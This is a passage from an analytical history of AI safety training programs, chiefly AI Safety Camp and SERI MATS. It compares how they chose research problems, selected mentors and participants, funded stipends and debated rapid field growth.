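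The camp's intended audience had changed considerably. Shimi described the ideal applicant as someone who had read enough to care about alignment and wanted to contribute, but who did not yet feel they had "enough research taste and grasp of the field" to choose their own problems. Research taste is a sense of which questions are worth pursuing and which approaches are likely to work. Some projects required no particular skills, while others required knowledge of subjects such as evolutionary genetics or history.

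Some of the problems were not conventional research questions. One team worked on a tabletop role-playing game about alignment, based on an idea of Kokotajlo's. A list from several mentors could therefore include projects that would have looked odd under the 2018 criteria, which favored small extensions of recent papers.

In his announcement, Shimi emphasized what newcomers lacked, while Ellen said that the organizers had changed the format to serve the mentors better. The two explanations are compatible. Under the old format, mentors heard from a team only after it had chosen a topic, which might not interest them or match their expertise. Under the new one, mentors could spend their limited time on problems they already cared about, and applicants who did not know what to work on no longer had to choose a topic.

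Neither explanation depends on a finding that participants' questions had led to worse research. The organizers are not known to have compared the quality of projects before and after the change, and Ellen, who was one of the people responsible for it, was writing while the sixth camp was still running. The organizers' stated reasons and the earlier trouble with advisers are strong evidence that mentors were scarce and hard to match with teams, but much weaker evidence that newcomers had bad ideas. Mentors also did not gain full control by choosing the problem, since Ellen estimated that at least half the teams explored angles their mentors had not planned.

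### Research leads from 2023

The organizers soon began to look for people who could set the direction of a project and whose experience fell between that of the newcomers and the senior mentors. For the seventh camp, which they planned to hold in Europe in September and October 2022, they wanted to support about six past participants and reviewers who had some experience guiding research. Each would invite independent researchers to work on a neglected area.

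Linsefors, who had not organized the camps in between, returned to help run the eighth, held online from March 4 to June 18, 2023. AI Safety Camp (2023) advertised 14 projects, each with a research lead who had proposed it. The lead guided the project, decided what to do when the original plan failed, and did research like the rest of the team. A team coordinator, who could also be the lead, scheduled meetings and checked on progress. Each member agreed to work at least ten hours a week.

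Two of the 14 projects came from the camp's founders. Linsefors led a review of what neuroscience had found about the basis of human values and preferences, and Ellen led a project on whether people could control artificial general intelligence at all.

Later that year, Linsefors and Ellen put out an open call for people to lead projects in the January to April 2024 camp. A year of doctoral study was enough to meet the formal requirements, as was an internship at an AI safety organization or a completed program such as SERI MATS or an earlier AI Safety Camp. Leads could propose someone else's idea if they understood it and credited its source.

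AI Safety Camp's organizers promised at least one call to everyone who applied on time. Applicants had four weeks after the first deadline to improve their proposals, with comments from the organizers, former research leads and other reviewers. The organizers judged only the revised version. They opened applications for team members once the project plans were ready. The project leads reviewed those applications, and the organizers would help only if a project attracted an overwhelming number.

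This order dealt with both faults the organizers had found in 2018. Applicants knew the question and the lead before they applied, so they no longer had to find a team after being admitted. Reviewers the camp already had also gave outside comments on proposals while they could still change, so the organizers did not need to find a specialist for every topic at short notice.

Most participants still worked on someone else's question, as they had in 2022. But the people who posed the questions could now be recent participants, and they had to do the work with their teams. The disadvantage was that a lead might have only a little more experience than the other members. A team under a first-time lead could have a clear question and a committed leader but lack the kind of supervision that the 2022 mentors were meant to provide.

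### The format in 2025 and 2026

AI Safety Camp has kept this basic design and grown. For its tenth edition, from January to April 2025, it received 405 applications for 32 projects. Applications rose by 65 percent from the previous edition, and projects by 19 percent.

The projects varied widely in subject and size. AI Safety Camp's summary of the results listed experiments on how language models use punctuation, a proposed legal course on liability for AI, and a campaign to hand out flyers in San Francisco several days a week. One team had three members and another had 23, far above the limit of four that the first organizers had recommended.

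Some projects were close to mentor-led research in practice. Abram Demski, a former MIRI staff member, gave weekly talks on his own research agenda and met each of his four team members individually almost every week. All four helped revise his paper on it, and two became co-authors. The camp applied the same rules to him as to a doctoral student with a first proposal, so readers can infer little about a team leader's experience from the label "research lead".

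For the eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, AI Safety Camp changed the title of the people running its projects to "project lead," which suited a program that now included activism and policy work. Anyone leading a project to stop harmful AI development needed experience overseeing similar work, or a solid plan to recruit people who had it. Leads had to spend at least ten hours a week on the camp and could submit two proposals but lead only one. The organizers considered how each project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could do it in three months, and whether the applicant had the skill and time to finish it. They also rejected projects they thought would advance AI capabilities more than safety.

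The organizers still influence the range of questions, because each applicant works on the proposal with the organizer whose ideas fit it best. According to AI Safety Camp's 2025 funding appeal, Ellen coordinated the projects on stopping or pausing AI and Robert Kralisch coordinated those on conceptual and technical research, while Linsefors took a break from organizing and stayed on as an adviser. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, an organizer offers to take projects that have a well-defined aim of helping to pause or stop AI and that consider other communities' concerns. Applicants can choose their own question, but they have a better chance of being accepted if it matches an organizer's view of what is useful.

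A lack of money has also limited the camp. In 2023 it planned to offer about $1,000 to each team member who wanted a stipend and $1,500 to each lead, but when it invited leads for 2026, it had no funds for stipends. In its 2025 appeal, the camp acknowledged that many other programs now trained newcomers, but argued that it was worth keeping, partly as an inexpensive way into the field and partly as a home for unconventional projects.

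AI Safety Camp sought $126,000 for the basic costs of its twelfth edition, including organizers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The organizers also planned to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously during the application process, partly to help participants develop better research intuitions. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists November 13 to 29, 2026 as the period for joining a team.

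## SERI MATS, from one mentor to a set of mentor streams

SERI MATS began in the autumn of 2021 with problems chosen by a mentor, an approach that AI Safety Camp took four years to adopt. The only mentor in the first round was the MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger, who chose the reading, drew up the list of problems and decided who could continue. Two larger rounds followed in 2022. By the end of that year the program had 17 mentors, and it told scholars that they should leave with a research direction of their own.

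Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang founded the program. Both had already worked on hackathons and summer research programs for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to the ARM Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks from AI. They wanted to help people who had finished an introductory reading group on AI safety but had no obvious way into part-time or full-time research.

### The trial in late 2021

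The organizers found their first candidates through AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course run from Cambridge, England. They asked its discussion group leaders to recommend promising participants, then interviewed the people recommended. Those they accepted entered a six-week paid trial at ten hours a week.

Participants first worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then chose a piece from his set, usually a post on the AI Alignment Forum, and wrote a distillation, a clearer and fuller version. The organizers expected 10 to 15 distillations and planned to publish a couple a day in December. They invited readers to vote and comment, but Hubinger would use the posts to decide who went on to the next stage.

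A distillation is a reasonable assignment for a beginner after 60 hours. It shows whether the writer has understood a difficult argument, and other people can use it even if the writer has no original ideas yet. But it is weak evidence of whether the writer can find a good question.

Participants who passed had two months to work on a problem from Hubinger's list of subproblems, alone or in a team. The organizers hoped to support them for longer if Hubinger thought their research was good. Scholars could choose which post to rewrite, which problem to work on and whom to work with.

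Open Philanthropy supported the round with three grants totaling $195,000. One of the scholars was Ryan Kidd, who had recently finished a physics doctorate in Australia and later became the program's co-director. In *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, a talk he gave after several more rounds, Kidd said the pilot had five scholars. If he meant those who reached the research stage, and each person in the trial wrote one post, Hubinger accepted between a third and a half of the trial participants into that stage.

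### Six mentors in the summer of 2022

The leadership changed almost at once. Kidd, one of the first five scholars, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he went to Berkeley during the pilot and gave the organizers recommendations, and that they invited him to help run the next round. Within months he was choosing the mentors. Zhang left to help start the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Warlop stayed for one more round, and Christian Smith soon joined Kidd as co-director.

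For the summer, the organizers took open applications and named Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao, Alex Gray, Hubinger and John Wentworth as mentors. According to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, they had asked each mentor for questions sufficient to identify candidates the mentor would be happy to supervise. People could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. The ideal applicant knew as much as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals, had done some technical research and wanted a career in alignment.

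The organizers and mentors had little time to read the answers carefully. The organizers extended the deadline from May 15 to May 22 but still planned to announce results by May 27, five days later, and begin on June 6. One applicant asked for news after May 27, then added that an acceptance letter had just arrived.

The program had three stages:

- From June 6 to July 1, scholars read about one research agenda and discussed it in groups, for an average of ten hours a week.
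- From July 4 to 15, each worked with a mentor in a "research sprint" to test whether the two suited each other.
- From July 25 to September 16, those who did well worked in Berkeley on an intensive research program.

Scholars received $6,000 for completing the reading and the sprint, and $16,000 at the end of the program. The organizers also paid for housing and office space.

Hubinger had judged a finished piece of writing in the trial, whereas the sprint let mentors see how someone worked for two weeks before agreeing to eight more. It also let scholars find out what the mentor was like.

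Some of the sprint's output still resembled the trial's. Four posts that link to the program's announcement appeared on July 18, the Monday after the sprint. One was a distillation of Hubinger's "training stories," his term for an explanation of what kind of model a training process should produce and why. Another, about training goals for large language models, took its main term from the same framework. These scholars used their mentor's vocabulary, as one would expect after four weeks of reading about an agenda and two weeks of trying to show they could contribute to it.

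The round was much bigger than the pilot. MATS's later summary, *Summer 2022*, counts 31 participants and seven mentors, one more mentor than the organizers had announced. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three grants for the round totaling $1,008,127, about five times what the funder had given for the pilot. The ARM Fund also supported the round.

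In October 2022 Open Philanthropy also gave $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, for office space and operations support for a London extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, 2022). The money was probably for the summer scholars, because the winter scholars did not reach Berkeley until January. Open Philanthropy later gave Conjecture another $245,000 for its work with the program in 2023.

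### Seventeen mentors in the winter

In September 2022 the organizers opened applications for a winter round with 17 mentors. *SERI MATS Program* (2022), the announcement, divided the places into streams, each with its own research agenda, description and selection questions. Hubinger's stream, for example, was about deceptive AI. The organizers assessed each application to a stream separately and warned that some mentors' questions were quite hard. They said one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

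Streams gave applicants a much wider choice of mentors than the trial had, but they had to choose whose agenda to join, and show that they could think about its problems, before they were admitted. This favored people who already knew one mentor's work well over those with broad interests and no preferred mentor.

Four of the summer's six mentors returned: Armstrong, Barnes, Hubinger and Wentworth. The newcomers included Nate Soares, who ran MIRI; Andrew Critch, who had helped found CFAR; Owain Evans; and Victoria Krakovna. Evans, Krakovna and Armstrong had commented on proposals for the first AI Safety Camp, but only after participants had picked their topics. As mentors, they could now set the topic and help choose the participants before any work began.

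The subject matter had widened too. During the trial, the organizers told a reader that by "alignment theory" they meant reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments. The program kept "theory" in its name, but the winter mentors included Neel Nanda, who studies how trained neural networks work by examining their internals.

Scholars began with six weeks of online training, at 10 to 20 hours a week, from November 7 to mid-December. Selected scholars then worked in Berkeley from January 3 to February 24, at 40 hours a week. The organizers were willing to halve those hours for very promising people with other commitments. Some scholars could continue for another two months, in Berkeley or London, if their mentors approved. The stipends were again $6,000 and $16,000, but this time they came from the Long-Term Future Fund because SERI could not provide funding.

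*Jesse Hoogland*, MATS's profile of a scholar from Hubinger's stream, puts the winter cohort at 58 scholars, an average of three to four per mentor. According to the announcement, each scholar would have one or two hours of meetings a week during the research phase. A mentor who met each scholar separately would have spent roughly three to seven hours a week in meetings, a serious commitment for someone with a full-time research job.

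### From the mentor's question to the scholar's

According to the winter announcement, mentors would choose each scholar's research direction at first, but by default scholars were supposed to develop their own as the program went on. The organizers described their main goal as helping scholars become strong, independent researchers.

People could also apply with their own research proposals, independent of any mentor's agenda. The organizers said this route would probably be more selective but that they would take outstanding applicants. MATS does not seem to have published how many people applied this way or got in. At least from the winter of 2022, following a mentor's agenda was the usual path through the program but not a requirement.

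Scholars needed funding to keep working on their own questions after the program. In the announcement, the organizers suggested that they look for a job at an alignment organization, stay in academia, or apply to the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund to work independently. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed the Future Fund, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, four days after the training began. Kidd said MATS had never taken FTX money, so the program could continue, but scholars who hoped to work independently lost one of the two funders the organizers had named. The collapse affected AI Safety Camp more directly, and its organizers did not pay the stipends they had committed to for their October 2022 camp.

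### Scholar support

A scholar who worked 40 hours a week and met a mentor for two of them spent the other 38 without supervision. In its winter announcement, the program promised some help from "technical generalist" staff, who would act as teaching assistants and sometimes assist with research mentorship. That winter it also introduced a Scholar Support team, which met scholars one-on-one to help them plan their research and get past obstacles. Staff ran workshops on research strategy, including how to break a large problem into smaller ones. Scholars organized some activities themselves, such as study groups on linear algebra and on the inner workings of neural networks.

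In a 2023 comment on *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, Kidd gave three reasons for having the team. It supplemented what mentors could offer, solved practical problems that would otherwise take time from research, and gave scholars someone to talk to about issues they would not raise with a mentor.

Scholars had good reason not to tell their mentors when they were stuck or losing interest, because mentors had a say in whether they received an extension. Kidd argued in *Air-gapping evaluation and support*, a short post from December 2022, that evaluating people and supporting them call for opposite behavior. A good evaluator looks for flaws and wants all the information available, while a good supporter needs people to admit their weaknesses, which they will not do if the evaluator might find out. He proposed giving the roles to different people and telling everyone what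 information would pass between them.

The arrangement works only if scholars believe that the staff will keep what they say confidential. Kidd's example of a confidential support role was the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, but a reader objected that this team did not keep support and evaluation separate. MATS had a further difficulty because its support staff worked for the program that admitted scholars and arranged their extensions.

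Scholar Support also made it a little easier for scholars to question their assigned problem. A scholar who suspected that a mentor's idea was a dead end could first discuss it with the support staff, who had not proposed it. The staff knew less about the subject than the mentor, though, and the scholar would still have to persuade the mentor.

### Why the program grew by adding mentors

Neither Warlop nor Zhang seems to have published a reason for starting with one mentor, but their plans suggest they were starting small. In December 2021 they said they would look for mentors beyond Hubinger, and they invited researchers he knew to get in touch if they liked a participant's post and wanted to supervise its writer. With one mentor, they needed only one reading list, one set of posts to distill and one person to judge the results, but the whole program depended on Hubinger's time and opinions.

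Kidd told Haimes that for the summer of 2022 he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him, or who happened to be around the Berkeley office where he was working. Gray was one of the people around the office. Afterward Kidd thought this was "a very arbitrary way" to help determine the future of AI safety. The program already had about 30 participants and had just received funding for 60, and he worried that it could steer the field in the wrong direction by favoring some research over the rest.

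To choose mentors, Kidd and his colleagues listed people he considered the field's best judges and asked them which researchers the program should work with. They approached those researchers and others, then asked the same experts to assess the ones who applied. Kidd did not say exactly when this process began, so it is unclear how many of the 17 winter mentors were chosen this way.

He called the result a "chain of trust." Experts help choose the mentors, and mentors help choose the scholars, so each decision falls to someone who knows the subject better than the program's staff. Kidd said that MATS had never had a uniform selection process because different mentors need different people. This comes closest to explaining why streams suited a growing program. Each new mentor brought an agenda, a set of problems and a way of testing applicants, so the staff did not have to become experts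 in any of them. The organizers' published theory of change added the scientific reason that nobody yet knew which agenda would work.

When a program trusts experts to select its mentors, whoever picks the experts indirectly chooses the research questions. Kidd said he had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and had built the committee from the experts it would consult. Haimes considered it a warning sign for a program to choose mentors according to what would get it funded. Kidd rejected that description and said the funder had not had a say in mentor selection for at least two and a half years. He conceded that in the early days the program had talked much more with the funder's grant managers about the kinds of research they wanted to support.

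Kidd was speaking several years later and had reason to present MATS as well run. But he had little to gain by calling his own early choices arbitrary or mentioning the funder's influence, so both admissions are probably accurate. They suggest that the questions scholars could work on in 2022 depended a good deal on what Kidd had read, whom he knew and what the main funder preferred.

### Three formats compared

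The winter 2022 round differed from MIRI's fellowship and the first AI Safety Camp in much more than who chose the problem.

| | MIRI Summer Fellows Program, 2016 | First AI Safety Camp, 2018 | SERI MATS, winter 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Topics from MIRI's agenda | Participants proposed topics and formed teams around the most popular | Mentor chose at first; scholar expected to develop a direction; own proposals possible but harder to get accepted |
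| Supervision | MIRI staff worked with fellows during the program | No teachers; occasional comments from outside researchers | One or two hours a week with a mentor, plus support staff |
| Selection | Application to the organizers | Interview with the organizers, then finding a team | Written answers to each mentor's questions, then a further selection after training |
| Pay | Free program, room and board | Donors covered the costs; no known stipend | $6,000 for training and $16,000 for the research phase |
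| Time | About two weeks, including three days of joint research | About six weeks of online preparation, then ten days together | 60 to 120 hours of training, then 320 hours in Berkeley |

Participants at the first camp chose their own topics and rated topic generation 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.19 in Prague six months later, according to figures AI Safety Camp compiled for each edition. The two camps used much the same format, so the low score in Prague may have had more to do with how the organizers ran topic generation than with letting participants choose.

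Pay affected who could take part. MIRI gave its 2016 fellows free room and board, which was enough for a student or an employee who could spare two weeks, but few people without savings could spend two months in Berkeley with only room and board covered. The second MATS stipend came to $50 an hour for 320 hours, and a scholar who completed both stages earned $22,000 for 380 to 440 hours.

The programs differed most in how much time they gave participants for research. If a research day at MIRI lasted eight hours, the three days of joint research gave each fellow 24 hours. The first camp scheduled seven days of team research, or at most 56 hours by the same measure, not counting any work the teams did online beforehand. MATS scholars had 320 hours, and although two or three seminars or workshops a week took up part of that, they still had several times as long for research as participants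 in either of the other programs.

With that much time, a scholar could start on a mentor's problem and still do serious work on one of their own. A scholar who followed the mentor's direction for six weeks and spent the last two on a new question would have had up to 80 hours for it. That is more than three times as long as MIRI's fellows had for joint research, and longer than the first camp's teams had together in Gran Canaria for the topics they had chosen themselves.

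## The arguments organizers gave for mentor-led research

When SERI MATS called for applicants in April 2022, Kidd and his fellow organizers added a theory of change that they said no applicant had to read. Five claims in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* explain most of the program's design:

- Alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have not agreed on its central problems and methods, so a program should support many agendas.
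- Working one-to-one with a mentor is the best and quickest way to learn alignment research.
- Mentor time is the limiting constraint.
- Rejecting a strong applicant is better than admitting a weak one.
- Many capable people stay out of the field because they lack money, contacts, peers or a tolerance for risk.

Later data and Kidd's own later statements bear on all five.

### Many agendas for an unsettled field

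The organizers hoped to "decorrelate failure" by supporting many agendas, so that one mistaken assumption would not make them all fail. If five agendas each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If all five succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, that chance is only 10 percent. Adding mentors therefore improves the odds only if the mentors disagree about important assumptions.

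In the summer of 2022, MATS had no systematic way to check this, since Kidd had mostly picked people he had read or met. By the winter of 2024–25, it had a panel of advisers who rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10. MATS had listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12. It generally accepted mentors who averaged 7 or more. It also chose some who averaged between 5 and 7 to add variety, partly because it suspected that the advisers had their own biases.

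Six of the 12 advisers worked on red-teaming or on control, research on limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do. Only one worked on agent foundations. If most advisers shared a doubt, it could have kept out several similar mentors at once, the kind of correlated failure the organizers wanted to avoid. That does not seem to have happened to the most theoretical work. The track that included agent foundations had 17 percent of the applicants and 16 percent of the accepted mentors. The share for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, fell more, from 28 percent of applicants to 18 percent of accepted mentors.

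Some critics still think the committee leads MATS to support the wrong research. In a comment on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), one of them wrote that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors and that experts in their field had taken part in a hard decision. The critic admitted not knowing the details and praised how MATS was run, but maintained that deferring to a committee did not excuse its leaders' choice of research.

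### Learning from a mentor

In 2022 the organizers argued that many people learn better by working with a mentor than by reading a curriculum. Kidd later expanded on this, saying that becoming a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, because experienced researchers know things that nobody has written down.

The MATS organizers gave no reason to think that one-to-one mentoring was better than doing research with peers, as AI Safety Camp's participants did, though few people would dispute that a mentor is better than a reading list. The organizers also hoped that scholars would be useful to mentors as research assistants. The prospect of an assistant may have helped them recruit mentors, but an assistant can run useful experiments for months without learning how to choose which experiments to run.

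MATS reported that fewer than half of its scholars in the winter of 2023–24 (38 percent) called mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Kidd has since put less weight on teaching. He told Haimes that selection had more effect than training, and that people develop research taste mainly by forming hypotheses and finding out which ones fail, whether their supervisor is good or bad. If he is right, alumni owe much of their success to abilities they already had, and the program helps partly by giving them time to practice.

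A mentor can also help by leaving someone alone to think. A MATS mentor who commented on *AI safety undervalues founders* had spent a 2017 internship with Owain Evans mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. The internship produced only some blog posts, but the mentor believed it led to deeper thinking later. The mentor argued that MATS scholars have less freedom to do this because projects that others can easily evaluate help their careers more.

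### Two responses to scarce experts

AI Safety Camp's founders had started from the same shortage four years earlier. AI Safety Research Camp, their February 2018 plan, described a bottleneck of "few experts being available to train or organize aspiring researchers." Their solution was to have participants mostly train one another. Linsefors and Ellen wrote after the first camp that a participant did not need to know every relevant fact, because the team was there to help.

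The camp wanted two to four sessions from each adviser. If each session lasted three hours and each adviser had one team of four, that came to between 1.5 and 3 hours of adviser time per participant. A MATS scholar in the winter of 2022 could expect about five times as much, 8 to 16 hours with a mentor over the eight weeks in Berkeley.

The founders also thought their method could start research communities in places with no experts, and gave China as an example. The MATS organizers tried to protect experts' time by choosing scholars carefully. They called the program "mentor-centered," offered to adapt its structure to each mentor's preferences, and let mentors leave whenever they wanted.

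In the camp's first year, a commenter on *What is the AI Safety Camp?* asked why effective altruists did not invite experts to propose projects and form teams within universities. MATS later built something similar outside universities.

Mentor time was probably the limit in 2022, when MATS accepted every mentor who applied, but not for long. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, and MATS had room for about 80. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in the summer of 2026. He also said that at least 100 of the mentors MATS had turned away were good enough, and that he had passed their names to other programs.

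Kidd still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, which may be true of the field as a whole or of its best mentors. But a program that turns away 100 good mentors is short of places for scholars, so it does not have the mentor shortage that the 2022 argument for strict selection relied on.

### When strict selection pays

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. A mentor has six hours a week for scholars, and each scholar needs two, so the mentor can take three. Ten people apply. Four are strong, and each would complete one useful project with full supervision. The other six are weak and would complete none. The mentor cannot tell the strong applicants from the weak ones without a test.

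| Approach | Who takes part | Useful projects expected |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test, which three strong applicants and no weak ones pass | Those three | 3 |
| Lenient test, which all four strong applicants and three weak ones pass | Three of the seven, picked at random | 1.7 |
| Very strict test, which only one strong applicant passes | That one, with four of the mentor's hours unused | 1 |
| Test unrelated to ability | Three of the ten, in effect at random | 1.2 |
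| No test, and half an hour of supervision a week for each person | All ten | 4 times a strong person's chance of success with so little help |

The strict test rejects one strong applicant, but the mentor had no place left for that person anyway. Here the MATS organizers' preference is clearly right. The very strict test does worse than the lenient one because it rejects good applicants while the mentor still has four hours to spare. The mentor could use those hours for research, though. If two hours a week of the mentor's own work were worth a third of a project, the very strict test's total would rise to about 1.7, nearly equal to the lenient test's.

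The last row is AI Safety Camp's approach, which beats the strict test if strong people with very little supervision succeed more than 75 percent of the time. If all ten applicants were strong, it would need a success rate of only 30 percent. Light supervision looks better when there is more untapped talent, so the MATS organizers' claim about a large population of capable outsiders also supports the camp's method.

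Strict selection also works only if the test identifies good applicants. Kidd said MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3 percent in the summer of 2025. He told Haimes that MATS rarely rejected really good people, but this is hard to know without tracking the applicants it turned away.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS data from five cohorts, found that in three cohorts the information in applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of scholars. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who was admitted but had almost no relation to those ratings. However, only admitted applicants were rated, and a relationship is harder to detect in a group that has already been filtered. The test may therefore have kept out some weak programmers, though it did not identify the better researchers among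 those admitted. The analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

Strict selection also takes up applicants' time. One applicant recorded 31 hours of work in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, including nine interviews in one week, though most people had fewer interviews.

### Talent held back by money and contacts

The program's stipends, shared offices and mentors addressed the barriers the organizers named, but the stipends were temporary. After the winter of 2023–24, scholars told MATS that they faced fewer obstacles to a career in AI safety, and that the two biggest remaining were funding and their publication record.

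Strict selection makes it harder to reach the people these barriers keep out. Someone without contacts in the field has had less chance to learn what a particular mentor wants. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, Kidd's 2023 response to critics of rapid growth, the median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 percent of scholars were undergraduates. An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills wrote in 2025 that it had been "incredibly difficult" to find a mentor who would make room for simply thinking about intelligence.

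Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best people, rather than those it could help most, because the best will soonest be able to lead research and supervise others. The argument makes sense if mentors are scarce, since one new mentor can help many beginners. But a program run this way will mostly speed up careers that have already begun.

AI Safety Camp is part-time and online, which suits people who cannot leave a job for two months. Linsefors has pointed out that some participants later got into MATS, and took this as proof that the camp supports people whom MATS's selectors do not yet recognize. It shows at least that people can start elsewhere and become strong enough for MATS, although some might have got in without the camp.

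### Whether mentors narrow the search

A program made up of mentor streams can cover only the research its mentors want to supervise. In 2022, the MATS organizers responded to this limitation by saying that scholars would work on a mentor's agenda for the first few months and later develop original agendas and train others.

In a later comment, Kidd warned that beginners who learned nothing from experts would be overconfident and keep making the same basic mistakes, but that if beginners simply deferred to experts, nobody would question the existing approaches. MATS guarded against the first danger by selecting people who could absorb a mentor's way of thinking, and against the second by having them examine their assumptions and debate with peers. Kidd added that MATS had generally not accepted scholars without mentors, so very few people probably entered through the route for independent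 proposals that it advertised in the winter of 2022.

*How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* lists the precautions the program took against deference to mentors. Staff told scholars to "download but don't defer" when learning how a mentor saw the field. A month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a plan that named the danger the project addressed and explained how the research would reduce it. MATS housed people from different streams together and invited speakers with opposing views. Several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged.

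These precautions could help a scholar notice a flaw in a mentor's agenda. They were less help to someone who arrived with a different agenda, because MATS had already chosen its scholars to suit its mentors.

Kidd acknowledged this limit when he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a program that brings academics from other fields into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) distinguished "iterators," who make progress within an existing approach, from "connectors," who link theory to experiments and sometimes start a new approach. He wrote that MATS was "far from the ideal training ground" for connectors because the program lasted only ten weeks before any extension, while connectors needed one to two years, and because it selected people to fit mentors' preferences rather than for their original ideas.

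A PIBBSS mentor who replied to *Why I funded PIBBSS* argued that a program that takes the top tenth of applicants by competence is unlikely also to get the tenth with the most varied intellectual backgrounds. But a more exploratory program does not automatically produce better ideas. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, wrote in the same discussion that she was not entirely satisfied with its first two years of research. She said many theoretical projects had seemed promising but led nowhere because they were not tested against real systems.

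Linsefors went further than Kidd. Defending AI Safety Camp when it was short of money, she argued that the solution to alignment might well be something nobody had thought of yet. She thought the only way to explore was to let people follow their own ideas and "avoid top down curation." She accepted any project with a reasonable plan and no large risk of harm, as long as its leader had thought about AI risk and could explain how the project might reduce it. She also argued that the camp could grow more easily than MATS, because leading a project with a written plan is easier than being a general mentor, and dozens of capable people would still be willing to mentor after MATS had chosen its mentors.

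"The only way" is too strong, since many teams at the 2022 camp departed from their mentors' plans. The quality of the ideas is also in dispute. A reviewer who considered a later camp for the Long-Term Future Fund recommended against a grant because almost none of the research directions or their leaders seemed exciting. But a lack of excitement might not distinguish a bad idea from an important new one. Kidd raised this difficulty with Haimes, asking of people who reject all the current ideas and want radically new ones, "How will you know it when you see it?"

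In 2022 Ellen compared close mentoring with quick comments on a proposal and a draft. He guessed that close mentoring was somewhat more likely than not to increase the total amount of research in the long run, and that teams working within established approaches would gain most clearly. But he expected it to make any team less likely to change those approaches. He agreed that mentors and participants might produce just as much by working on separate topics over the five months of that year's camp.

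Ellen was very unsure about the long run and had no data on it, but his guess points to a tension in the MATS organizers' case. If alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, one new approach could be worth more than many competent papers that use old ones, and a beginner has less to gain from mastering a mentor's methods. The organizers' best reply is Kidd's point about basic mistakes, since a beginner who knows what others have tried has a better chance of finding something new.

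### Growing the field too fast

In 2022 a memo against building a mass movement circulated among people working on AI safety. Critics of growth feared that a large influx of newcomers would lower the quality of the field's thinking. Kidd called such worries "real and important" and answered three of them in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (May 2023).

The first objection was that there would be too few jobs. Kidd replied that alumni had already started three teams or organizations that could hire others, including Apollo Research, and that he expected more employers and funders as interest in AI grew. He also counted it as a success when alumni returned to universities or industry and did more work relevant to alignment or gained skills they could use in it later.

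The second worry was that the program would train people who went on to make AI more powerful. Kidd thought most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly where people already cared about AI risk, and paid much less than an industry internship so that money alone would not attract applicants. Much of the argument depends on Kidd's guess that one more typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten typical researchers working on capabilities, so that a few scholars moving to capabilities work would not cancel out the benefit.

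In 2025 Kidd estimated that about 2 percent of alumni worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. But influencing people's careers can backfire. A person who helped MIRI recruit at its AIRCS workshops from 2018 to 2020 described the participant they had most clearly influenced. The participant arrived with little interest in AI safety, decided during their conversations to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

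Kidd's third subject was deference to mentors, and he described the precautions against it. His answer only partly addressed the original fear of dilution, because a newcomer can think independently and still lower the quality of the discussion.

By late 2025 Kidd had largely stopped worrying about dilution, and he wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he did not really understand the concern. He argued that programs and grantmakers could keep their standards high, and that a larger field would do more good even if the average researcher were weaker. One critic replied that filters get worse under pressure because people who feel entitled to a place learn to get past them. The critic also thought the quality of MATS participants had fallen for several cohorts. Kidd said that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had risen.

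The ratings in *MATS fellow selection* support neither of them. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four successive cohorts. But the mentors changed over that time, and Kidd agreed that more of them now cared mainly about how well scholars carried out research, not how much they knew about AI safety strategy. The ratings could therefore have stayed steady even if scholars' understanding of AI risk declined, as the critic feared.

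### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In early 2026 Kidd told Haimes that people running research groups said they already had more ideas than they could pursue and needed people to carry them out. People who run research groups naturally think well of their own ideas, and Kidd partly acknowledged this when he said MATS was doing the right thing "if they're right." A few months earlier, however, he had called for more incubators for new research agendas and more prizes for ideas. He also expected AI to take over some of the iterators' work, which could make room for more people who develop new theories.

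In the summer of 2026, MATS also began reviewing applications centrally for a whole cohort. About 2,200 people applied, according to *MATS fellow selection*, and language models graded the early stages. About 600 reached the stage where applicants chose streams and mentors ranked them, and about 120 received offers. This saves mentors' time, as the organizers wanted in 2022, but an unusual applicant can now be rejected before the one mentor who might have wanted them sees the application.

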